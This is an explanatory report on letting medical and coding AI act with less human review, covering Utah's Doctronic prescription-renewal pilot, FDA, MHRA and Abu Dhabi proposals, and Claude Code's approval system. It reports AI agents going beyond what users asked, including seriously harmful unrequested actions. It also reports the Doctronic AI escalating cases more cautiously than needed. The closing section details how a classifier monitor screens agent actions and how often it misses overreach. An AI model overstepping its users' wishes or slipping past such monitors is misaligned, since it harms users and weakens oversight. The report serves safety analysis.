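Utah allows only licensed practitioners to authorise prescriptions. Its legislature has kept that rule for AI, but in 2024 it created the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can arrange for a rule to go unenforced while a company tests a product. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it needs the consent of whichever agency regulates the field, in this case the Division of Professional Licensing. Zach Boyd, the office's director, acknowledged in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that the lines between medical professions are "kind of sacred", but added that his department "draws and redraws those lines all the time".

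The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is titled a draft but was signed in October 2025. For 12 months, the Division promises not to act against Doctronic for practising without a licence or for breaking certain telehealth rules, as long as the company follows the agreed procedure. Either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The promise binds only the Division, so injured patients can still sue and federal law still applies.

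### From pill bottle to pharmacy

A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software reads the drug and dose, then checks them against Surescripts, a network that holds records of what pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over.
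3. The AI asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests the patient should have had.
4. The AI applies clinical guidelines. It either approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician, which the agreement calls escalation.

The pharmacist can see that an AI generated the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. Patients can also ask for a physician at any point. The AI is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. Each renewal costs $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

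Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* lists 190 eligible drugs, and the list in the agreement includes statins, antidepressants, contraceptives, inhalers and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances such as opioids and stimulants, injections, and short courses of antibiotics. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is not quite accurate, because the same memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes requiring a blood test for people who take the diuretic chlorthalidone.

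Laboratory results are hard to check because Surescripts shows what a pharmacy dispensed but doesn't include a doctor's findings. In the memorandum, the office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full health record, but recommended only that the company encourage patients to share their record or have a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline both. A strict requirement would exclude many people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate. The office also noted that ordinary renewals often involve little checking. Clinicians approve them in batches, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill based on dispensing records alone.

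The office conceded, however, that missing information matters most in chronic disease, the focus of Doctronic's service. It also argued that a strict requirement would add little safety, partly because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That reason will no longer apply once a drug leaves phase one.

### What the 250-case threshold counts

The signed agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
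|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals, once a month |

The AI becomes autonomous in phase two. Physicians still review every renewal in that phase, and review by sampling begins only in phase three.

Healthesystems describes the first threshold as 250 patients, whereas Dinsmore describes it as 250 renewals in each drug class. The agreement as signed supports Healthesystems, because it counts patients and does not separate them by drug. But the state has since changed the rule. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and only with the office's approval.

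This change made the requirement stricter. The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes. If the new groups match those classes, physicians will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before all the groups can leave phase one. Under the old rule, a rarely requested class could have advanced after a few cases, based on results for other drugs.

The agreement also requires Doctronic to report how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy does set minimums for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. Agreement must exceed 98% on Legion's first 250 requests and 99% on the next 1,000.

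### The first results

The state published results for roughly the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports as percentages. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and physicians judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, this works out as follows:

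| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Escalate | 193 | 87 | 280 |

The 65 disputed renewals matter most for safety because in phase two they would have gone straight to the pharmacy. The physician wanted more information in these cases, such as a laboratory result, so many of the patients might eventually have got the same drug. About three months into the pilot, the state's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that Doctronic had rated the disagreements as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, but the office judged them unlikely to harm typical users.

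Legion's test requires agreement above 98%, which allows at most four disagreements in 250 cases. At its own rate, Doctronic would have had about 22 and failed. The comparison is a little unfair, since Legion's drug list is much narrower and physicians may rarely want a blood test before renewing an antidepressant.

### What agreement with physicians can show

A high agreement rate is evidence that the AI decides much as physicians would. *Healthcare AI*, the state's presentation to the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The rate at which physicians agree with each other is a better standard than perfect agreement, because careful physicians differ about when a patient needs another test.

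But the reviewers relied on information that the AI had gathered. If a patient on a blood thinner forgets to mention unusual bruising, the AI and the physician may both approve the renewal, and the state will count this as agreement. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that its chair, Alan Smith, warned in May that patients may leave out part of their medical history, intentionally or not.

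The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and presumably knew what the AI had recommended, so loyalty and automation bias could have raised the agreement rate. A harder test would use independent physicians who see the patient's full record but not the AI's decision. Doctronic could also insert unsafe test renewals into the review queue to measure how many its reviewers catch.

In *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, the company also cites 99.2% agreement with physicians on treatment plans, based on its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone. Choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from noticing that a drug a patient has taken for years no longer suits them.

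### How many cases would reveal a rare harm?

Most renewals are safe whoever approves them, so the danger lies in rare cases. Suppose a system causes serious harm with probability *p* each time, and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* cases is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

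*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The same calculation gave the figure of one in 165 for the Sedasys trial.

| Cases with no serious harm | Highest rate compatible with that record |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

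A record of 250 renewals without a serious injury cannot rule out a rate as high as one in 83, though nobody expects the rate to be that high. Even completing phases one and two without a serious injury would not rule out a rate of about one in 400, if each patient had one renewal. At that rate, a service that might handle 100,000 renewals a year would cause 240 serious injuries annually.

The rule of three also shows why counting by medication group matters. If blood thinners made up 2% of the first 250 cases, the AI would have handled only five cases involving them. The rule is inaccurate for so few cases, but the exact formula shows that five cases without harm are compatible with a harm rate as high as 45%.

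Phase one has another limitation, because the physician can stop a dangerous renewal before it hurts anybody. A clean record in phase one therefore shows that the AI and the physician are safe together. To predict what will happen without the physician, the state has to count the dangerous recommendations that physicians rejected, and they may not notice all of them. If they notice a share *d*, the highest compatible rate becomes

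*p* ≈ 3 / (*n·d*)

With 250 cases and reviewers who notice half of the dangerous recommendations, that is 2.4%.

By phase three, physicians would learn of rare errors slowly. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, physicians check 5% of renewals, and they notice 80% of the dangerous ones they check. They would find one dangerous renewal for every 25,000 renewals issued. The patient might have been taking the drug for weeks by the time a physician found the error. Complaints from patients and pharmacists would probably reveal some problems sooner.

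### Tuning away caution

Reducing the 87 overcautious escalations per 1,000 requests would be an obvious improvement, since each one delays a patient and takes physician time that a $4 fee can hardly cover. The state is in no hurry to reduce them. In its data sheet, quoted by TechTarget, it calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, and the office maintains that its agreements give companies nothing to gain by escalating less.

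A less cautious AI would probably also stop escalating some cases that need a physician. Suppose Doctronic adjusted the AI so that it approved two-thirds of the cases it now escalates unnecessarily, but also 5% of those it escalates correctly. For every 1,000 requests, it would approve about 68 more, of which about 10 needed a physician. That is one in seven of these additional approvals, compared with one in 11 of the renewals it already recommends. The adjustment would still look good in the statistics, because patients would wait less and the rate of unnecessary escalation would fall sharply.

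It would also make the earlier results less relevant, since physicians had tested a more cautious system. The agreement provides for "regular updates" to the system's safety parameters, but has no provision for returning to phase one after an update. Michelle Mello of Stanford, who co-wrote the review of software lawsuits described earlier, warned in JAMA Health Forum that companies may substantially change a product after it is adopted without facing the same scrutiny again. She calls this "scope creep", according to TechTarget. Utah has since listed her as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group.

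### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was running. In its letter, the board argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, in which a physician must consider side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

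The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Boyd and the head of the licensing division replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal in phase one, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They also complained that the 11 board members who signed the letter had acted outside a public meeting. The board ratified the letter unanimously at its May meeting, where two members explained why they had not signed it.

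The state's reply reasonably answered the demand for immediate suspension. It did not settle whether phase two would be safe, which was the harder part of the board's complaint. The board only advises the state, so it could not stop the pilot, but its criticism led to changes. In its May memorandum, the office proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. It also proposed asking patients about bleeding before each renewal of three blood thinners, with a physician taking over if the patient reports any warning sign. People on those drugs would have to see a physician after about 90 days and then twice a year. The state has confirmed that it removed flecainide and the headache drug butalbital.

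Doctronic's founders reply that "the status quo is the biggest risk", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*. They cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medication as prescribed. In its proposal, the company adds that all but five Utah counties are short of primary-care physicians in at least some areas.

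The access problem is real, but the 125,000 deaths are a poor measure of what faster renewals could achieve. People also stop taking drugs because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness. About three months into the pilot, the state had no robust evidence of its benefits.

Much of the gain in access may also come in phase one, when a patient with no regular doctor can already ask the AI for a renewal at midnight, although a physician must approve it. Renewals can usually wait a few hours for approval, so the case for removing the physician depends mainly on cost. Removing physicians could still help patients if paying for their review would make the service too expensive to offer widely.

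### Whose name is on the prescription?

Mello also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its AI injures someone. In its terms of service, the company stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice," denied having a doctor–patient relationship with patients, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. It now bars companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. They must also carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or self-insure by paying claims from their own funds. If a company self-insures, a patient's protection depends on how much money the company has.

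Every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, even if that physician has never seen the case. The office says this guarantees that somebody is accountable, and that the professional standards for these physicians are "untouched". But in the agreement Doctronic signed, the Division promises not to discipline a physician for unprofessional conduct if they merely serve as the named prescriber and have no direct contact with the patient. That is fair to physicians, who would otherwise answer for decisions they did not make, but it means the name protects patients less than it seems to. Patients can still sue the physician or the company.

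### Expansion in October 2026

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced more pilots and a partnership with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise plans for women. Neither had started as of 8 October (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*). The state had already approved a dental project that tests whether hygienists with an AI tool can make some diagnoses without a dentist (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026).

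The biggest step is Nolla Health's pilot, in which an AI issues first prescriptions instead of renewals. It treats mild to moderate acne in adults, using photographs of the face and a fixed set of creams and gels. It may not prescribe pills, and it excludes people who are pregnant or breastfeeding. ASCO AI in Oncology describes three stages:

- A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients.
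- For the next 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions every day.
- After that, physicians review a sample every week.

Utah says its safeguards for pilots of this kind require two independent physicians to approve each prescription in the first stage, and at least 95% agreement before the second. A serious injury would return the system to full physician review, which Doctronic's original agreement does not provide for. By the rule of three, 100 cases without harm are compatible with a harm rate of up to 3%. That rate may be tolerable for acne cream, since most of its side effects are mild and go away when the patient stops using it.

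Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, questions whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. The federal exemption for decision support probably does not cover the app, because it deals directly with patients. Utah says its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority.

Outside evaluators will examine new proposals before the state approves them. For the pilots that diagnose and treat patients, auditing firms and academic organisations will also check the AI's decision logs and test its safeguards. An independent evaluation of Doctronic has also begun. These checks should reduce the state's reliance on physicians the companies employ, but an auditor who reads only the logs will not know what a patient failed to mention.

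It is unclear whether any of Doctronic's medication groups has left phase one. All were still in it in April, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's later account of the 250-prescription rule does not mention any that has advanced. The original agreement was due to expire in October 2026, and according to that account, the office had yet to decide whether to extend it. Doctronic tells patients that a physician does not need to approve each renewal, which is true of the later phases but was not true of phase one. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the office says it expects companies to publish the date of each phase change and the results that justified it.

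## Proposals to license medical AI in stages

Utah's phases come from the state's agreement with one company. Between August and October 2026, regulators and advisers in the United States, Britain and Abu Dhabi published plans that could apply to many products. To varying degrees, these plans resemble the training of doctors. A medical graduate passes examinations, treats patients under a supervisor who checks the work, and makes more decisions alone as the supervisor gains confidence. A licensing board can later restrict or revoke the doctor's licence.

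### The FDA's examination for software

On 18 August the FDA released a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, such as language models. The agency's notice, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, invited comments until 19 October. The notice states that the paper is not guidance, proposes no policy change and does not address whether the FDA has legal authority to carry out the ideas it discusses.

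Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA wants to assess AI much as medicine assesses people. According to Innolitics, the agency cites three earlier works for this approach: the supervised-practice model of Patel and Blumenthal in JAMA Health Forum, a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in JAMA, and an article by Freyer and colleagues in Nature Medicine. The FDA's version has an examination, then a trial under conditions closer to real care, then checks for as long as the device is in use. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares applications to the FDA, had been urging the agency since 2024 to adopt some of the same ideas.

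The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Software would need less evidence to prescribe antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a clinician than to start clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. It would need a lot of evidence to tell a patient whether chest pain warrants a trip to hospital, even though it would only be giving information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the requirement. This is stricter than the approach in *Sampson*, where the court dismissed a claim against a developer partly because its licence left decisions to physicians.

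The examination would test the finished product rather than the language model inside it. Examiners could check whether the product recognises emergencies, stays within its permitted tasks, indicates when it is uncertain and calculates doses correctly. Software would lose marks for sending everyone to the emergency department, whereas Utah called excess caution welcome in a new system. For agents that carry out several steps, the FDA would also look for human checkpoints before irreversible actions, so a largely autonomous agent might still need a person to approve some of those actions.

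The FDA lists five ways to confirm the examination results, from least to most rigorous. The weaknesses in the last column are not from the FDA's paper.

| Method | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes data from past patients | It cannot ask those patients anything new |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs during real care, but its output stays hidden from that care | Nobody learns what would happen if people acted on it |
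| Standardised patients | Trained actors consult the device | Actors may describe symptoms more clearly than sick people do |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge how the device handled real cases | They may defer to it, unless they judge blind |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow patients as the device is used | Rare harms require very large numbers |

Shadow deployment avoids a likely weakness of Utah's first phase, because the AI's output cannot sway clinicians who never see it.

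For medical questions with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". The choice could decide whether a device passes. In the three studies of eye examinations cited earlier, ophthalmologists detected 33%, 34% and 73% of diabetic retinopathy cases, as judged by an expert standard. Software that detected half of the cases would outperform the ophthalmologists in two of those studies but still miss the other half. That might be acceptable in a town with no ophthalmologist, but not at a clinic that has a good one.

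A maker that wanted its software to act more independently would have to supply more evidence, which the FDA would judge. Test graders, whether people or language models, would have to be independent of both the maker and the developer of the underlying model. After approval, the maker might periodically repeat the examination against the original pass marks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for drift. A failed re-examination would be an obvious reason to withdraw autonomy, but a discussion paper creates no procedure for withdrawing it.

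The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before approval tests one version of the software on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring also catches failures that nobody predicted, but only after patients have been exposed. Somebody also has to carry it out, and Ethicon, for example, never finished its post-approval studies of Sedasys. The exchange makes more sense for insulin doses than for cancer checks, where mistakes take much longer to appear.

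### Provisional authorisation in Britain and Abu Dhabi

Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025, which reported a year later. The MHRA's *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* compares the commission's main proposal to the L-plates that British learner drivers display on their cars. The MHRA would first allow a new AI model to be used under close supervision and within tight limits. If the model proved safe and effective in real care, the agency would grant a fuller authorisation.

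The MHRA would therefore judge models on evidence of how they perform with patients, not on an examination alone. The commission also suggested giving the agency stronger enforcement powers, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). The agency could need those powers if a model performed badly and its maker resisted restrictions. None of this is law, and the government will respond separately, according to the page for the final report, MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026).

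A program that advises doctors could pass its probation, receive a fuller authorisation and still only advise them. The public might prefer that. According to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Henrietta Hughes, the commission's deputy chair, said patients want to know that AI "supports rather than replaces clinicians". If the MHRA used the scheme to remove clinicians from decisions, it would have to explain how that fits with what patients told the commission.

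Abu Dhabi has gone further towards treating software as a practitioner, at least in name. In October its Department of Health published an AI Clinician Framework, which covers the research, authorisation and oversight of AI systems that perform clinical activities. Emirates 24|7's *DoH publishes AI Clinician Framework to guide responsible research* (2026) describes physician accountability as central to the framework. Yesil's *Abu Dhabi Regulates Autonomous Clinical AI Deployment* (2026) adds that the framework covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous tools and requires them to refer complex cases to physicians.

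Physicians would therefore still oversee an authorised system in Abu Dhabi, and it would not move on to unsupervised practice as a doctor does. The requirement to refer complex cases depends on the software recognising them, and Goodman and Morgan consider such recognition one of AI's weak points. A department that authorises these systems can presumably withdraw authorisation, but a physician who is accountable for a system also needs the power to stop it the same day.

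### UpDoc: a language model around a fixed dosing rule

In June 2026 the American company UpDoc announced what it called the first FDA-cleared medical software with a language model that talks to patients. The FDA had cleared it on 23 December 2025, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). Adults with type 2 diabetes speak or type to UpDoc's app, which guides them through changes in their insulin dose.

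Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that a fixed algorithm, not the language model, calculates the insulin dose from a plan set by the patient's doctor, and that the FDA cleared the app in the same product category as drug-dose calculators. This design prevents the model from inventing a dose, but the algorithm still needs correct information. If a patient says their glucose is 115 and the app records 150, even a perfectly reliable algorithm could recommend too much insulin. An insulin pump does not have this particular problem because it gets its readings from a sensor.

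A clinician must still prescribe UpDoc. According to the FDA's decision summary, clinicians set a plan for each patient, including what to monitor and how to change the insulin dose. The software then helps them follow the patient's reported readings, use of medication and progress. People with type 1 diabetes should not use it. UpDoc appears to belong at Liu and Liu's level A3, where software changes a dose within limits clinicians set beforehand.

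UpDoc's clearance is weak evidence for licensing AI like a doctor. The company had to show only that its product could safely help patients follow somebody else's instructions, not that a language model could practise medicine. The clearance does suggest that the FDA will accept a language model in direct contact with patients if conventional software controls the dangerous step.

### ADVOCATE: a heart-care agent with an AI overseer

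The US government is also paying for an agent that would make more of the decisions itself. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) announced its ADVOCATE programme for cardiovascular care in January 2026. The agent's intended tasks include reading patient records, arranging appointments, advising on diet and physical therapy, and writing and modifying prescriptions (American Hospital Association, 2026).

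ARPA-H has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of a four-year programme worth $62.7 million. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the programme, calls the planned agent a "clinician-extender" that would provide some care by itself. According to the agency's first announcement, it would bring in the clinical team "as needed". ARPA-H wants the FDA to authorise the agent, and Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* reports a three-year timeline. ARPA-H hopes to set a precedent for generative AI in high-risk care, so the FDA's decision could affect many later products.

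ADVOCATE will also fund a second AI system to monitor the clinical agents after deployment. In its discussion paper, the FDA likewise asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. Unlike Bainbridge's plant operators, an AI overseer could check every decision without getting bored. But it might share the agent's blind spots. Suppose the agent makes a dangerous mistake in one case in 1,000 and the overseer misses 10% of those mistakes. One in 10,000 cases would then go wrong unnoticed. If half the mistakes come from a weakness both systems share, and the overseer misses all of those and 10% of the rest, the rate rises to about one in 1,800. The FDA's rule that graders be independent of the maker and the model developer would make sense for overseers too.

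ARPA-H estimates that the technology could save $28 billion a year among people with heart failure alone, and says that lack of access to a clinician is often the barrier to treatment. Both are good reasons to try the agent, but they would also make its autonomy hard to withdraw once health systems relied on it.

### The American Medical Association's objection

In June 2026 the American Medical Association adopted policies stating that AI should be "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker", according to its *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*. Under the policies, physician oversight is essential whenever AI is used in patient care. Pierce, in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, reports that the association also seeks regulations requiring physicians to lead any use of AI in healthcare.

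On this view, AI cannot be licensed as a physician however well it performs. The FDA asks how much evidence a given degree of independence requires, whereas the association's position implies that no amount would be enough. There is a serious argument for that position, although doctors have an obvious interest in it. A medical licence certifies skill and also identifies a person who must answer for decisions. A board can question a doctor, whose livelihood depends on the outcome. A company whose software lost its licence could sell a successor under another name.

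A company can accept liability for software, as IDx agreed to do for its eye-screening system. The American Medical Association endorsed that arrangement in 2019, and it would have had no need for a liability rule if it thought autonomous systems should never exist. It also issued a governance framework for AI agents in October 2026, according to *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions* (Gleeson, 2026). Its members evidently expect to work with agents even if they oppose licensing them.

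State law is a further obstacle. The FDA decides which devices companies may sell, but states decide who may practise medicine. An AI agent could therefore pass a federal examination and still be unable to prescribe in most states without a change like Utah's. The law firm McGuireWoods warns companies that deploy clinical AI to consider both federal and state law.

### Where the trainee analogy fails

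Passing an exam is weaker evidence of competence for a model than for a doctor. A doctor who passes has also spent years with patients, and a doctor's skill at one task usually carries over to others. A model can score well because its training data included the questions or close copies of them, which the FDA's paper lists among the problems with public tests. Language models transfer some ability between tasks, but success at renewing statin prescriptions would be poor evidence that a model can manage heart failure. A licence for AI would therefore have to name particular tasks, as device approvals already do, and the FDA would test whether long conversations or deliberate manipulation can make the software go beyond those tasks.

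A doctor's competence is unlikely to change over a weekend, but a developer can replace an AI model in that time, perhaps without telling the company whose medical product depends on it. Innolitics proposes rerunning a test every night to detect such changes. That should expose a general decline, but not a rare fault. If an update introduces an error in one case in 1,000, a test of 1,000 cases has a 63% chance of including at least one affected case. Even then, if the model normally gets 95% right, the test might show only 51 wrong answers instead of 50.

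A long safe record also says less than it seems to about the next update. Vara's mammography software went through ten updates during the PRAIM study. If each update has the same independent chance *u* of introducing a serious fault, the chance that all ten are sound is

(1 − *u*)^10

If each update independently has a probability *u* of being dangerous, the chance of ten sound updates in a row falls to 5% when *u* is about 26%. Ten sound updates are therefore compatible with one in four being dangerous, even if each version treated many thousands of patients.

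The most important difference from doctors is that copies of a model fail together. Suppose 1,000 clinics have one doctor each, and every doctor has a 1% chance each year of developing a bad habit that harms ten patients. In a typical year, about ten doctors will do so, harming about 100 patients in total, and the total will rarely exceed 200. If all 1,000 clinics instead use the same model, and it has a 1% chance each year of a fault that harms ten patients per clinic, the average is still 100 patients a year. But nobody is harmed in 99 years out of 100, and 10,000 patients are harmed in the other. Doctors share errors too, for example when a guideline is wrong, but few errors spread to all of them at once.

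Identical copies also have advantages. If each of the 1,000 clinics records 30 cases without serious harm, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about one in 10,000 on that version's rate of serious harm. No trainee could complete the 30,000 cases this requires. Engineers can also correct a fault in every copy at once, while each doctor with a bad habit has to unlearn it separately.

Regulators could keep much of this benefit by controlling both how many patients a new version treats and how closely people supervise it. If the faulty version had gone to ten clinics first, and monitors had caught the fault there, it would have harmed 100 people instead of 10,000. Britain's L-plates could work this way if the MHRA applied them to major updates as well as new products.

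Withdrawing autonomy is harder for the same reason. When a trainee makes a serious mistake, a supervisor can take over that trainee's patients. If regulators suspended an agent that makes one decision a month for each of 100,000 patients, and each decision takes a clinician five minutes, health systems would suddenly need about 52 full-time clinicians. Those clinicians would also need to have kept up their skills in the work the agent had been doing. Before promoting an AI system, a regulator that wants to be able to demote it would have to make sure that enough clinicians with those skills will still be available.

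## Approval of actions by AI agents outside medicine

Medical regulators are still discussing how to reduce human review in stages, but software developers have already reduced it for AI agents that write code. An AI agent is a system that can use tools to take actions, such as running programs, editing files or sending messages. Much of the public data on how people supervise agents concerns Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic has a commercial interest in customers requiring less human approval, though it has also published some unflattering results about its own safeguards.

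### How approval works in a coding agent

A programmer gives the agent a task, and the agent works through it by reading files, changing them and running commands. People can supervise this work in several ways:

- **Approving a plan.** The agent describes what it intends to do, and the user accepts or rejects the plan before work starts.
- **Answering permission prompts.** The agent pauses before an action and asks the user to allow it. The user is then a human in the loop.
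- **Interrupting.** The agent works by itself while the user watches and can stop or redirect it, as a human on the loop.
- **Reviewing finished work.** A programmer reads the proposed changes before they become part of the main code. This can stop a bad change to the product, but it is too late to stop a command that has already deleted a database.

Claude Code originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Users could write rules that always allowed certain commands, or turn the prompts off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a third option, in which software answers most of the prompts. Reading files and editing those inside the project need no approval, and the user can inspect and undo the edits later. A second language model, the classifier, checks everything else. A fast filter clears most of these actions, and the classifier reasons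 at more length about any that the filter flags. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to approve an action. A blocked agent looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, a person has to decide.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to.

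In the earlier calculation, wrongful overrides were the main drawback of review, because rejecting a correct diagnosis can harm a patient. Wrongly blocking a coding agent's action usually leads to just one retry. If a dangerous action does 1,000 times as much harm as a retry, this classifier is worth using even if only one action in 200,000 is dangerous. The same reasoning would favour human approval if people read the prompts carefully and we ignored the value of their time.

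### What users do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and more experienced users of Claude Code, using data from before the company changed the default setting. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approved everything automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
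| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but now do so by monitoring it and stepping in rather than by approving each action. This is a reasonable reading of the two trends, but the data do not show how well the monitoring works. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, or because interrupting is the only way to communicate with an agent that never pauses. People who trusted the agent from the start may also have been more likely to keep using it.

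Many interruptions have nothing to do with safety. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. Monitoring is also getting harder. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, which is longer than people can usually keep watching for rare events. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds.

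Anthropic also examined agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, perhaps because complex tasks have too many steps to approve one by one. Both figures are upper limits, because the software that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

In Claude Code, the agent partly compensated by asking for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This kind of oversight depends on the agent recognising when it needs help, which Goodman and Morgan doubted medical AI could do. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

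### An experiment with dangerous commands

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone does not show that they are careless, because most commands are safe. Anthropic therefore had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they knew was a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier. Its published totals imply these results:

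| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Using both would have raised the share only to 89.6%, because the testers blocked just 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

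The testers' performance also fell with repetition, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Clinicians in the experiments on automation bias followed wrong advice too often, but few of those results were this poor. The testers may have done worse partly because they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Users with a valuable database might read prompts more carefully, but they also answer far more of them than anyone did in the study.

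Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work.

Many users had already stopped reviewing commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Without the classifier, those users would realistically have had no check at all, just as a person in cardiac arrest without a public defibrillator would have had to wait for an ambulance.

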